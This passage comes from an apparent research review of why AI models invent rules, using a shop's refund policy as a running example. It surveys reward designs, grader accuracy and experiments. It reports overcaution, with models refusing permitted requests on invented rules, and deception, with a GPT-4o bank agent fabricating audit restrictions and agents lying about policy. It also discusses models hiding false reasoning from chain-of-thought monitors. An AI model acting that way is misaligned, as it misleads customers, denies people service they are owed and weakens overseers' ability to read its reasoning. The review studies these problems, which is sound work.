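| gpt-oss-20b | 0.83 → 0.92 | 50.9% → 27.1% to 35.6% |

Compliance improved for every model on every specification, and over-refusal fell clearly for two of the three models. These results are encouraging, but the over-refusal figures, which come from XSTest, are less reliable than they look. Every percentage for Qwen and gpt-oss is a multiple of 1/59, so the test apparently used only 59 prompts, and a 15-point drop means nine fewer refusals. The Llama figures fit a test of 450 prompts, the size of the full XSTest. Since 200 of those prompts are unsafe, Llama's rate may include correct refusals.

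No part of this training checks whether a cited rule exists. The judge looks for violations, and an answer can follow every real rule and still cite an invented one. The researchers criticise simpler methods for producing "hallucinated constraints" in synthetic data, but their own published algorithm doesn't check the preferred answer at all. If the model refused a permitted request and cited an invented rule, that refusal could enter the training data as the answer to imitate.

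As in deliberative alignment, the training examples leave out the specification, so the model has to learn the rules. Llama complied better when trained with DPO than with GRPO on the same pairs. Neither run used a grader that checked citations, so the comparison doesn't show how GRPO would do with one.

### GSPR: rewarding the verdict and the category

A developer can leave the policy in the prompt so that the model doesn't have to recall it from memory. This is common for guardrails, separate models that check messages to or from a chatbot and block those that break the rules. A guardrail that invents a prohibition causes over-refusal even if the chatbot would have answered.

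Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, trained a guardrail on 167 policies from 19 different classification schemes, including human resources rules from technology companies. The prompt lists a selection of policies, and the model reasons about a message, calls it safe or unsafe, and names the category it violates. For a safe message, the right category is "not applicable". The reward is

R = format × (α₁ · verdict + α₂ · category)

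where the two weights add up to 1, and verdict and category each score 1 if they match the label and 0 otherwise. The format score is 1, 0.5 or 0. It falls to 0.5 if the model adds a lot of text after its reasoning, and to 0 if the model mixes languages, repeats itself or ignores the required layout.

Suppose the shop uses such a guardrail to flag refund claims that break its policy. The listed violations are a missing receipt, goods that aren't faulty, and software bought more than 14 days ago. With equal weights, the rewards would be:

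| Claim | Reasoning | Output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, three weeks, with receipt | None of the listed violations applies | Safe, not applicable | 1 |
| The same kettle | All goods have a 14-day limit, but staff can waive it | Safe, not applicable | 1 |
| The same kettle | All goods have a 14-day limit | Unsafe, late software | 0 |
| Kettle, three weeks, no receipt | All goods have a 14-day limit | Unsafe, late software | 0.5 |
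| The same kettle without a receipt | A refund needs a receipt | Unsafe, missing receipt | 1 |

The category score is a partial check on invented rules. It penalises the fourth response, which reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason, whereas a reward for the verdict alone would not. But it checks only the category the model names at the end, so the second response earns full marks even though the model makes up both a rule and an exception to it.

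GSPR's version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the two weights keep their intended effect. Li, Zeng and colleagues report that the model names the right category far more often than an earlier guardrail trained with reinforcement learning on fixed policies, so the category reward seems to have worked.

However, the model's first examples of reasoning may have taught it to misstate rules. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the correct verdict and category for each message, asked it to explain them, and filtered the explanations with simple text patterns. An explanation written to fit a known answer can get the rule wrong, and text patterns won't detect that. OR-Bench was also part of the training data, so a good score on it would be weak evidence of how often the model over-refuses new requests.

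### gpt-oss-safeguard: reading the policy at run time

OpenAI took a similar approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that read a developer's policy and label content under it. The developer can change the policy without retraining the models, which avoids the problem of a model remembering an outdated policy. However, OpenAI says in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that the models can be too slow to run on all of a platform's content, and that it uses smaller classifiers to decide what its internal version should examine.

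The models can invent rules even when the policy is in the prompt. OpenAI warns that their reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that reflects neither its own standard policies nor the policy in the prompt. OpenAI put no direct optimisation pressure on this reasoning in training, so whatever rewards it used for the labels, none directly penalised a false clause in the reasoning. It also put no direct pressure on the reasoning of the underlying gpt-oss models, and some of their published transcripts misuse policy.

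### AdaGuard: a limited reward for sound reasoning

Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) reward the reasoning itself in *ADAGUARD*. At the bank Capital One, they trained small guardrail models to check a message against a list of policies in the prompt and to reason only about the policies that seem difficult.

The reward for a verdict depends first on whether reasoning helped. When the model reasons about a policy, the software also samples a verdict without reasoning and compares the two. A language model judge, gpt-oss-120b, then reads the policy and rates the reasoning from 1 to 5. One of its rubrics, "policy fidelity", gives the lowest mark to reasoning that applies a rule not in the policy or ignores a rule that is in it. Another requires the model to state the policy's scope exactly, and a third requires it to address any exceptions.

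If Q is the overall rating, the software multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by

m(Q) = 1 + 0.5 · (Q − 3)/2

which runs from 0.5 for the worst reasoning to 1.5 for the best. Two limits stop the model from earning points for good writing alone. Good reasoning can't soften the penalty for a wrong verdict, and it can't earn a bonus where the model would have been right without it.

| Effect of reasoning | Base reward | Best reasoning | Worst reasoning |
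|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a wrong verdict | +1.5 | +2.25 | +0.75 |
| Not needed, on a hard policy | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Not needed, on an easy policy | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Verdict is wrong either way | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.13 |
| Turns a right verdict into a wrong one | −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.88 |

This is the only method in this section whose reward directly penalizes an invented rule in the reasoning even when the verdict is right. The penalty may be small, because policy fidelity has a weight of 0.25 within one of three groups of rubrics. If the three groups count equally, a trace with top marks for everything except fidelity has a rating of 4.67, and its multiplier drops only from 1.5 to 1.42. An invented rule should lower some of the other marks too, and small differences can still matter when the sampled verdicts are equally good, because the training software rescales the rewards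 within each group of samples. But a correct verdict always earns a positive reward, however bad the reasoning.

The model can also avoid the judge by giving a verdict without written reasoning. If the verdict is correct, it earns 1.0, as much as or more than a correct verdict with needless reasoning, and the multiplier doesn't apply. Kazemi Rad and colleagues chose this deliberately because they want a fast guardrail, but it means the judge doesn't check rules the model applies without stating them.

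They didn't count invented rules, so their results don't show whether the quality reward reduced them. Adding the quality reward to the comparison with no-reasoning verdicts raised the F1 score on new policies from 78.1 to 80.0. It also raised the share of policies the model reasoned about from 25% to 37%, which could explain part of the gain. A version with neither the quality reward nor the comparison also scored about 80, by reasoning about almost everything.

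On XSTest, which required separating safe prompts from unsafe ones, the guardrail scored an F1 of 87.3 without reasoning, 91.7 with reasoning on every policy and 90.0 when it chose whether to reason. WildGuard, an older guardrail that doesn't reason, scored 93.2. F1 counts missed violations as well as false alarms, so these figures don't measure over-refusal alone.

A separate filter for the training examples raises doubts about how well a language model can detect outside rules. The filter used the same judge model to reject reasoning that relied on criteria from outside the policy. A human annotator scored 82 examples on the same criterion and agreed with the judge on 85% of them, but mostly because nearly all the examples were acceptable. The published statistics imply that the annotator and the judge both passed 68 examples, both failed only 2, and disagreed on the other 12. The reward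 uses different rubrics, so its judge may do better, but the task is much the same.

| Method | Is the policy in the training prompt? | Does training check that a cited rule exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment | Removed before fine-tuning | OpenAI's announcement describes no separate check |
| SpecAlign | No | No |
| GSPR | Yes | Only for the category named at the end |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Yes | Not in the reasoning |
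| AdaGuard | Yes | Yes, as part of a judge's rating |

### Should a penalty apply to the reasoning?

Grading the reasoning can catch invented rules that don't appear in the answer. Suppose the shop assistant's reasoning includes "refunds close after 14 days", but its answer is only "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". A grader that sees only the answer could mark the refusal as wrong, but it couldn't identify the false belief behind it. If the answer happens to be right, as with the ten-day kettle, that grader would find no error at all. Earlier experiments that graded reasoning for factual accuracy had mixed results, but they at least show that it is possible.

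The argument against penalizing invented rules in the reasoning is that the model could learn to hide the rule instead of dropping it, just as a penalty on its answers could teach it to refuse without an explanation. The assistant might write only "this request doesn't qualify" in its reasoning and refuse as before. The shop would then lose its best clue to why the assistant refuses. OpenAI accepts some hallucinated policy text in the reasoning because it cares more about being able to read how a model reaches its classification.

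In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several laboratories argue more broadly that a model's written reasoning is useful for spotting misbehaviour only if it reflects how the model reaches its decisions, and that optimising the reasoning directly may weaken that link. They call for more research on the trade-off instead of ruling such training out. They also warn that leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't guarantee that it will reflect how the model decides, because training can still shape it indirectly.

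The line between grading reasoning and leaving it alone is blurry. Deliberative alignment fine-tunes the model on selected reasoning, and OpenAI describes the method as supervising the process as well as the outcome. Companies have also graded reasoning by accident. According to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, graders could see the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and Anthropic made a similar mistake. OpenAI argued that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed. This is mildly reassuring, but deliberately penalizing particular sentences would probably put much more pressure on the reasoning than using a grader that could merely see it.

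Some training on the reasoning may even make it more revealing. Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that carries more information about its output. The quantity they maximise is the mutual information between the reasoning C and the output Y,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. In three models whose reasoning had become uninformative, the training restored most or all of what a monitor could learn from it. It also helped with models that had no such damage.

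This weakens the claim that any pressure on the reasoning is harmful, but it doesn't support a penalty for invented rules. The new objective rewards reasoning that predicts the output, whether or not the reasoning is true. "Refunds close after 14 days" strongly predicts a refusal, so the objective would keep rewarding the assistant for writing it. The invented rule would be easier to find, but the developer would still have to correct it some other way.

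Developers could require the assistant to state the rule behind a refusal in its answer, and apply the penalty there. A grader with the policy could then check the rule without grading the reasoning, although the stated rule might not be the real reason for the refusal. Whichever text the grader reads, counting invented rules won't show whether the model has dropped a false rule or hidden it, but the rate of wrongful refusals can help. If the 14-day limit disappears from the reasoning but the assistant still refuses refunds for three-week-old kettles, it has probably learned only to stop mentioning the limit.

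## Tests of graders: how well invented rules can be detected

Every penalty for invented rules depends on a grader that can tell them from real ones. Tests suggest that graders catch most false claims when given the right source, but that many also reject a large share of true ones. If only a few of the rules a model cites are invented, most of the penalties can fall on real rules. Few researchers have tested graders directly on invented rules, and much of the evidence comes from the related task of applying real rules.

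### Five checks on one refusal

If the shop's assistant refuses to refund the three-week-old kettle because "refunds close after 14 days", a thorough grader would make five checks. The refusal could fail each check under a different policy.

| Check | A policy under which the refusal fails | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the clause exist? | The policy sets no deadline | The complete policy |
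| Does the assistant quote it correctly? | The deadline is 30 days | The exact wording |
| Do its conditions hold? | The 14-day limit covers only software downloads | The facts of the purchase |
| Does an exception apply? | The 14-day limit covers all goods except faulty ones | Every clause that modifies the limit |
| If no clause states the rule, does it follow from a broader principle? | Customers must report faults "within a reasonable time" | Judgement about how far the principle reaches |

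A program can look up a clause and compare its wording, but checking whether the clause's conditions are met takes facts that may not appear in the conversation, such as what the customer bought and when. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes agents that break company rules through normal-looking actions because the model can't see the records or permission systems that contain the deciding facts. A grader that reads only the conversation can't see those facts either.

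Missing documents cause a similar problem. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a language model compared 11 loan applications with 36 lending rules and found 11 of the 13 known departures from policy. It also marked a rule as broken because its input lacked some of the documents needed to satisfy the rule. That verdict was accurate for the file it had, but using it as a training signal could penalize a correct decision.

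The last check is the hardest. If customers must report faults "within a reasonable time", the assistant can fairly say that reporting a broken kettle the day after it failed is soon enough. A fixed 14-day limit doesn't follow, because the policy never mentions that number. A workable test is whether the conclusion follows from the clause and the facts alone or needs a premise the model supplied, though graders will still disagree about borderline cases. The assistant can also turn a fair inference into an invented rule by presenting it as the policy's wording.

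### Looking for contradictions or for support

A grader that looks only for contradictions, like the one Chen, Asai and colleagues used, will pass the 14-day limit if the policy sets no deadline, because nothing in the policy contradicts it. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) treat contradictions and fabrications as separate tasks in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. They define a contradiction as a claim that conflicts with verifiable facts and a fabrication as one that is made up, unverifiable or unsupported, so an invented deadline would usually count as a fabrication.

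A grader that requires support will catch the invented limit if it has the whole policy, but it will also penalize real rules that are missing from its evidence. Suppose the assistant correctly tells the customer that national consumer law entitles her to a repair. If the shop's policy doesn't mention that law, a grader with only the policy can't tell the real rule from an invented one. Training could then teach the assistant to stop telling customers about their legal rights.

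Invented rules also fall under "not found in the evidence", so giving that category its own, smaller penalty doesn't solve the problem. The grader needs either more complete evidence or a good reason to treat its evidence as complete.

### Graders that check citations

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight language models as graders of citations. They took 624 pairs of a claim and a cited page from a long report on 25 topics, from Antarctic penguins to zoning laws, and altered about 60% of the claims in 19 different ways. Some alterations resemble mistakes about rules: an invented detail, a specific truth stated too broadly, or outdated information. Six models proposed the reference labels, and a human reviewer checked them all and settled disagreements.

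The graders were told to fail a claim if the page contradicted it, didn't contain it or left it unverifiable. They rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the easiest ones.

The graders' main error was to reject good citations. Depending on the model, they rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that the page supported. Only about 115 of the 624 citations were supported, so these rates are imprecise. The graders were also too strict about whether a page was relevant to the claim. They judged between 43% and 72% of citations relevant, whereas 79% were relevant according to the correct labels.

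Leung and colleagues warn that a strict grader could train a model to hedge too much or cite too little. Paying more for a grader wouldn't reliably fix this. The most expensive grader cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but their scores for judging support differed only within the margin of error.

The closest test of invented rules comes from the customer-service experiments in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*. The grader, GPT-5.1, checks for false statements to customers, including made-up policies, fees and deadlines. It must quote the agent's words, and a program discards the flag if the quotation isn't in the transcript. This removes flags based on invented quotations, but the grader could still be wrong about whether a statement is false.

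Two people labelled 60 items to check the graders against. GPT-5.1 matched their consensus 92.8% of the time, and 9.3% of its flags were wrong by that consensus. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better, matching 95.0% of the time with 2.4% of its flags wrong, but the software couldn't read 1.7% of its verdicts. These results are good, but the sample is small and mixes invented rules with other false statements. A larger share of flags would be wrong if false statements were rarer than in this sample.

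### Applying rules that exist

Several other benchmarks test whether a model can apply rules given in its prompt. A grader needs this skill to check conditions and exceptions, but a model could get full marks on these benchmarks and still fail to notice an invented rule.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the labels were right for every policy. The larger version scored 46.3%, compared with 52.2% for OpenAI's internal safety model and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model. These scores probably understate accuracy on individual labels. If each prompt contained ten policies and errors were independent, a model that labelled each policy correctly 93% of the time would score about 48%.

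*Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) presents a small but difficult test. It has nine company policies and 225 requests, just under half of which violate exactly one policy. A model has to name the violated policy or answer that the request complies with all nine. Cisneros-Velarde tried 13 methods on six open models, and each model's best accuracy ranged from 33.3% to 55.1%.

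A program that approved every request would score about 53%. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored 53.3% by doing nearly the same, and identified the violated policy in only two requests. The best model, gpt-oss-120B, wrongly found violations in about 46% of the compliant requests. When a request did violate a policy, the model gave the right answer 56% of the time and named at least one wrong policy 36% of the time. A grader with these error rates would often misapply rules.

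Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *COMPASS*, tested chatbots for eight simulated organisations, each with a list of things the chatbot may do and a list of things it must not do. They also tried putting a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, in front of the chatbot to block forbidden requests. This filter does much the same job as a grader. The table shows how often five chatbots responded correctly:

| Request | Chatbot alone | With the filter |
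|---|---|---|
| Plainly allowed | 98% to 100% | 93% to 95% |
| Allowed, but looks forbidden | 80% to 97% | 35% to 38% |
| Plainly forbidden | 13% to 40% | 97% |
| Forbidden, but disguised | 3% to 20% | 54% to 61% |

Some requests look forbidden but are allowed. In one, a person whose colleague has collapsed, clutching their chest, asks a healthcare chatbot for the emergency cardiac unit's number and the right entrance for the ambulance. The policy forbids diagnosis but allows information about facilities. The filter seems to have blocked roughly six in ten allowed requests that look forbidden. If a developer used its verdicts as a reward, training would penalize many correct answers. The filter uses GPT-4.1-nano, which is small and cheap, so a stronger model might do better.

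Exceptions make the task harder still. For *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The simplest have about 16 rules that a model can check separately. The next level adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditional rules, which can turn acceptable behaviour into a violation. The hardest policies have a similar structure but use fictional concepts that the model must learn from the prompt.

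A model has to list every rule that the conversation violates, typically about six. The figures show how often the list was exactly right:

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
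| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This scoring is strict, and GPT-5.5's lists were often nearly right. Of the rules on either its list or the correct list, 10% were on only one of the two lists at the simplest level, 15% at the next and 31% at the hardest. There is no human score for comparison.

When the rules were separate, a common mistake was to match keywords without checking what the conversation meant. For example, GPT-5.5 could treat a statement that the chatbot had only reported, or had denied, as the chatbot's own view. When rules had exceptions, models often relied on one phrase that seemed to trigger the exception and overlooked context that ruled it out. A grader for the shop might make this kind of mistake by applying the limit on software downloads when the customer mentioned downloading the kettle's manual.

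| Test | Does it test invented rules? |
|---|---|
| Leung and colleagues | Partly: some claims contain invented details, but few are about rules |
| Customer-service grader | Yes, mixed with other false statements |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | No, it tests labelling under given policies |
| Cisneros-Velarde | No, it tests finding the policy that a request violates |
| COMPASS | No, it tests following lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour |
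| SafePyramid | No, it tests applying given rules and their exceptions |

### Why most penalties can fall on real rules

A grader can be right most of the time and still give most of its penalties to real rules. In a hypothetical example, a model cites 1,000 rules, 5% of which are invented. The grader catches 80% of the invented rules and wrongly flags 10% of the real ones.

| | Cited | Flagged |
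|---|---|---|
| Invented rules | 50 | 40 |
| Real rules | 950 | 95 |

The grader is right about almost 90% of the citations, but 95 of its 135 flags, or 70%, are on real rules. That share rises as the model improves and invents fewer rules. If only 2% of the rules were invented, 86% of the flags would be on real ones.

The balance between missed errors and false alarms matters as much as overall accuracy. Liu and colleagues measured both on answers based on supplied documents. Three of their graders had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and on sound answers), at 82.5% to 82.7%. Two of them, jev and pplx, are "decision models", which return a verdict and a probability but no explanation. The third, gpt-6-sol, is a general language model. The last column applies their error rates to the example in which 5% of the rules are invented:

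| Grader | Faulty answers missed | Sound answers flagged | Share of penalties on real rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 47% |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 78% |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 85% |

These error rates come from whole answers, few of which concern rules, so the last column is only an illustration. It suggests that the grader that catches the most errors may also penalize correct citations most often.

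### What the model learns from a noisy grader

In the made-up example, the grader flags 80% of invented rules and only 10% of real ones, so a model that can tell them apart gains by dropping its inventions. But if the reward contains only penalties, the model gains much more by citing no rules at all. Replacing all 50 invented rules with real ones would cut the number of penalties from 135 to 100, while citing no rules would cut it to zero.

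A reward for citations that pass can counter this. Suppose a citation earns 1 point if it passes and loses L points if the grader flags it. If the model thinks a rule has probability q of being real, the citation passes with probability 0.2 + 0.7q. Citing the rule then pays on average when

q > (0.8L − 0.2) / (0.7(1 + L))

| Penalty | How sure the model should be with a perfect grader | With the example grader |
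|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 43% |
| 3 | 75% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 100% |

With a small penalty, the noisy grader makes the model slightly more likely to cite doubtful rules, because some invented rules pass and earn a point. With a penalty of 9, citing a rule can't raise the model's expected reward, even when the rule is certain to be real. A developer who kept raising the penalty to eliminate the last few invented rules could therefore stop the model from citing real ones. GRPO's rescaling would change the exact thresholds.

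This calculation assumes that the grader's errors are random and so tend to average out over many samples. Consistent errors don't average out. If the grader never receives the document containing the shop's warranty terms, it will flag every mention of the warranty, and the model will learn not to mention it. Exceptions are probably at particular risk because they are hard for models to judge. The assistant might then state the general rule but leave out the exception that would have given the customer a refund.

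### Making rules easier to check

The shop could add a sentence to its policy: "These are the only grounds for refusing a refund." The invented 14-day limit would then contradict the policy, so even a grader that looks only for contradictions could catch it.

*AgentSkiller* (2026) applies a similar idea in a system that generates training data for agents. The language models writing its company policies often invented business rules, such as one that checked a customer's "premium status" when the database had no such field. The system therefore forbids policies from referring to information outside the database, and a second language model compares each policy with the database's structure and corrects violations. This catches rules that depend on non-existent data, but it could miss an invented 14-day limit, because a shop's database would normally contain purchase dates.

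A closed list of rules works only if it is complete. A shop can decide that its own policy contains no other rules, but it can't decide that for consumer law. A closed list also leaves less room for fair inferences from broad principles. The shop could allow these inferences if the assistant names the clause it is interpreting and says that its conclusion is an interpretation.

The shop could also number its clauses and require the assistant to cite a number with every refusal. Software could then reject numbers that don't exist and print the official text beside the answer, so no language model would have to judge whether the clause exists or what it says. The assistant could still cite a real clause that doesn't support the refusal, so a grader would have to check the conditions, the exceptions and any inference.

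Clause numbers would make that job smaller, since the grader could focus on one rule. SafePyramid suggests that this can help a lot. On policies with exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b went from 2.0% to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time. However, Zhang and colleagues supplied the relevant parts of the policy with each rule, so the shop would have to link each clause to its exceptions in advance and keep those links up to date.

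### Second opinions and human audits

Using several graders helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three graders each have the error rates in the made-up example and make errors independently, and the software penalises a citation only if at least two of them flag it. Together they would catch about 45 of the 50 invented rules and wrongly flag about 27 of the 950 real ones. The share of penalties that fall on real rules would drop from 70% to 37%.

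Real graders often make the same mistakes, so combining their votes helps less than it would if their errors were independent. When Liu and colleagues took a majority vote of their three best decision models, balanced accuracy rose by about one point for factual contradictions and fabrications. For answers based on supplied documents, the vote did worse than the best single model.

A cascade, in which the best model decides most cases and software sends the ones that model is least sure about to a second model, worked better. It raised balanced accuracy on the supplied documents from 82.7% to 84.6%, at a small fraction of gpt-6-sol's cost. A cascade can't correct mistakes that the first model makes confidently. This would be a serious limitation if gpt-6-sol were the first model, because it stated at least 90% confidence in 69% of its errors, but it is less serious for most of the decision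 models.

People could also review the flags before the model receives any penalty. In the example, a perfect review would prevent all 95 wrongful penalties per 1,000 citations. But a training run with 1,000 prompts, eight answers to each and three citations per answer would produce about 3,240 flags in one pass through the prompts, and reviewing them all would be slow and expensive. A developer could instead audit a sample for real clauses that the grader keeps flagging, then correct the grader's evidence or instructions.

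Cases where graders disagree are good candidates for human review. In the citation benchmark, the six labelling models disagreed on 378 of 1,248 decisions. On those cases, no model was reliable enough to replace the human reviewer. Individual models matched the reviewer's verdict 38% to 85% of the time on relevance and 43% to 67% of the time on support.

Auditing only the flagged citations can't reveal the invented rules that the grader missed. In the example, 10 of the 865 citations that passed are to invented rules, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one. A more efficient check is to plant invented rules in otherwise correct answers and count how many the grader catches. The developer could also include real rules that look unusual to measure false alarms.

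## Behavioural experiments: when models invent rules

Some situations make a model more likely to invent a rule, and a developer can change many of them without training the model. Two experiments from 2026 created such situations, one with a simple board game and one with a bank's support agent. Neither involved training a model with a hallucination penalty, so they provide only indirect evidence about penalties.

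### A game in which no move breaks a rule

*Phantom Guardrails*, a board-game experiment by Wang and colleagues, examines self-repairing software, in which a language model reads logs of an agent's failures and adds filters to the program around the agent. The experiment tested what the model would do when there was nothing to repair.

The model sees twelve short games. Each move names a square on a four-by-four board, such as B2, and is tagged as legal. The model may switch on any of four filters, or none, and gives a one-sentence reason. One filter repairs garbled moves, one adds notes to the board, one blocks moves off the board, and one blocks "special-rule violations".

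The researchers built the game so that they know in advance whether the special-rule filter is needed, and nobody has to judge it. The filter acts only on an illegal version of castling, a special move in chess. The program that generates the games can write only a letter from A to D and a number from 1 to 4, so it can't produce a castling move. One appears only if the researchers insert it by hand, and a separate program checks every record for it.

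Five models each did 12 runs in most conditions:

| What the model saw | Runs with the special-rule filter on |
|---|---|
| Illegal castling moves, inserted by hand | 60 of 60 |
| Legal moves with no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Legal moves, with a square repeated in some games | 15 of 60 |
| Legal moves that share a column, follow a diagonal or use the corners | 0 of 180 |
| Repeated squares, and a note that the rule set is complete | 0 of 60 |
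| Repeated squares, and an instruction that doesn't presuppose failures | 0 of 60 |

Repeated squares look like violations of a rule found in other games, such as noughts and crosses, where a player can't use a square twice. GLM-5.1 justified the filter by citing "the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice", which this game doesn't have. The columns, diagonals and corners were just as regular but matched no familiar rule, and no model invented one for them. The shop assistant's 14-day limit may likewise come from other shops' policies.

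The original instruction told the model it was looking at "failing games" and should remove the failures. The neutral version called them "logged games" and asked which filters they justified. With the neutral version, GLM-5.1 still identified the repeated squares but treated them as poor play.

The note about completeness said that the rule list was complete and that a move with a legal tag broke no rule, "stated or unstated", which comes close to giving the answer. If a shop tells its assistant only that "this policy is complete", the assistant has more to work out, so the effect might be smaller.

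Results also varied greatly between models. GLM-5.1 switched on the unnecessary filter in 11 of its 12 runs with repeated squares, Qwen3.7-Max in three, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in one, and the other two models in none. Three more models that the researchers tested later did so in two of 36 runs. The evidence that the two changes in wording helped therefore comes mainly from GLM-5.1, which went from 11 inventions to none each time. The other four original models produced only four inventions in 48 runs, too few to show that the wording helped them.

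### Why the useless filter stays

Wang and colleagues then let the models add filters over four rounds. After each round, a program counted how many of the twelve games showed no failure. It accepted any proposal that didn't lower the count, and accepted filters stayed active.

On games with only legal moves, the count is twelve out of twelve before the model does anything. The special-rule filter has nothing to block, so the count stays at twelve and the program accepts the filter. The process doesn't allow removals, but even if it did, the score would give no reason to remove the filter, because the count would still be twelve. The filter was on in 1 of 60 runs after the first round, 8 after the second, 10 after the third and 11 after the fourth.

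The neutral instruction didn't prevent inventions here, even though the models could see the perfect score. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which never used the filter in the single-round tests, added it in 5 of 12 runs. The researchers attribute this to the models' role of proposing additions.

A stricter program accepted only proposals that raised the score. This mostly worked, but on games with some real failures, the useless filter was accepted in 2 of 60 runs because the model had proposed it together with two useful ones. The best results came from requiring the model to name a game in which the filter would have prevented a failure, and checking that game. With this requirement, the useless filter was never accepted, and both useful ones were accepted in all 60 runs. The check was necessary because some models cited games that didn't contain the violation.

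Letting models remove rules would also help. In a related experiment, models that reviewed an overbuilt set of filters removed the useless one 88% of the time. But when researchers gave them a false record saying that a useful filter had achieved nothing, they removed it 96% of the time. A wrong score can evidently lead models to remove a real safeguard as easily as they remove an invented one when the score is right.

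### A bank agent with no honest way out

The models in the game could always choose to add nothing. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo of J.P. Morgan, 2026) studied an agent without that option. The paper uses the term "constraint-evasive fabrication" for cases where an agent's instructions rule out every honest answer, and it makes up an outside obstacle and presents it as fact.

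GPT-4o played a support agent whose customer wanted billing information. A separate program prevented it from opening the billing records, while its instructions required it to help and to stay in character. A second language model played the customer, who became more and more frustrated. The researchers then made the agent's situation harder in stages, numbered from 0 to 8. Stages 0 to 3 added threats and hints but closed no way out. The next four each closed one:

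| Stage | What changed | What the agent could no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A dashboard warned of violations | Reveal data from its prompt |
| 5 | The data disappeared, and the software watched for breaks in character | Say it was only an AI |
| 6 | The prompt said the agent didn't know the bank's policies | Cite a policy |
| 7 | The prompt forbade it to take back earlier statements | Admit a mistake |

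The researchers counted no fabrications in 360 turns at stages 0 to 3. The agent revealed data 62 times and dropped its character 26 times, which broke its instructions but didn't deceive the customer.

At stage 5, the customer asked what was going on after hearing for twelve turns that the records were loading. The agent blamed an "audit restriction" on the billing module. Seven turns later, it described a delayed hand-off between two computer systems. Its prompt mentioned neither the restriction nor the hand-off, only that the records were loading.

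The researchers ran eight long sessions of 60 turns each, four at stage 5 and four at stage 7, and found fabrications in six:

| Stage | Turns with a fabrication in each session |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8, 1, 5, 0 |
| 7 | 30, 23, 18, 0 |

The reported increase between the stages is 3.8-fold, but the stage 7 average includes that stage's session with no fabrications, while the stage 5 average excludes its own. When both averages are calculated the same way, the increase is about fivefold. Either way, four sessions per stage is a small sample.

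In similar tests, agents for four other parts of the bank made up obstacles, such as a backlog in the payroll database. The compliance agent was the exception at stage 5. Its formal manner allowed it to decline honestly by saying "I am not authorised to comment". The other agents may have invented obstacles because they lacked an honest way to decline, although the compliance agent did fabricate at stage 7.

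### What the bank study can and can't establish

Rodríguez and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and acknowledge that newer models may behave differently. They call the fabrications "spontaneous", but their setting is more artificial than that word suggests. Stage 2 gave the agent permission to offer plausible explanations, and stage 3 hinted at making them up. Each stage added to the previous ones, so the agent had presumably received both the permission and the hint by stage 5. At stage 7 it also saw examples of excuses and fragments of error messages, and it completed the fragments. The invented audit restriction at stage 5 is therefore better evidence of spontaneous fabrication than the error codes at stage 7.

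The counts also depend on the detector, which looked for made-up system failures. The researchers say that the agent cited non-existent audit restrictions at stage 4, yet they count no fabrications there. The figure of six in eight sessions therefore doesn't measure how often the agent invented rules, because the detector may have missed some and many of the fabrications it caught were made-up technical faults.

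The study claims that fabrication becomes irreversible. The researchers gave the agent the customer's real balance partway through six conversations. The agent used the figure when it hadn't yet fabricated anything, used it partly after one fabrication, and ignored it in the four conversations where it was given after two or more. But each combination of stage and timing had only one trial, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

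The customer-service tests in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* cover 18 models. In every kind of service except debt collection, 82% to 96% of the lies included a false statement of policy. These figures include lies the agents were told to tell. The agents always had an honest option, but some still lied when they had a business incentive, so an agent may invent a rule even when it isn't forced to lie.

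GLM-5.2, a later version of the model that invented most of the game rules, was one of the models that never lied under that incentive. The newer version may simply be better, but resisting a business incentive and resisting a misleading pattern may also be separate skills, so a developer would need to test both.

### Offering a true answer

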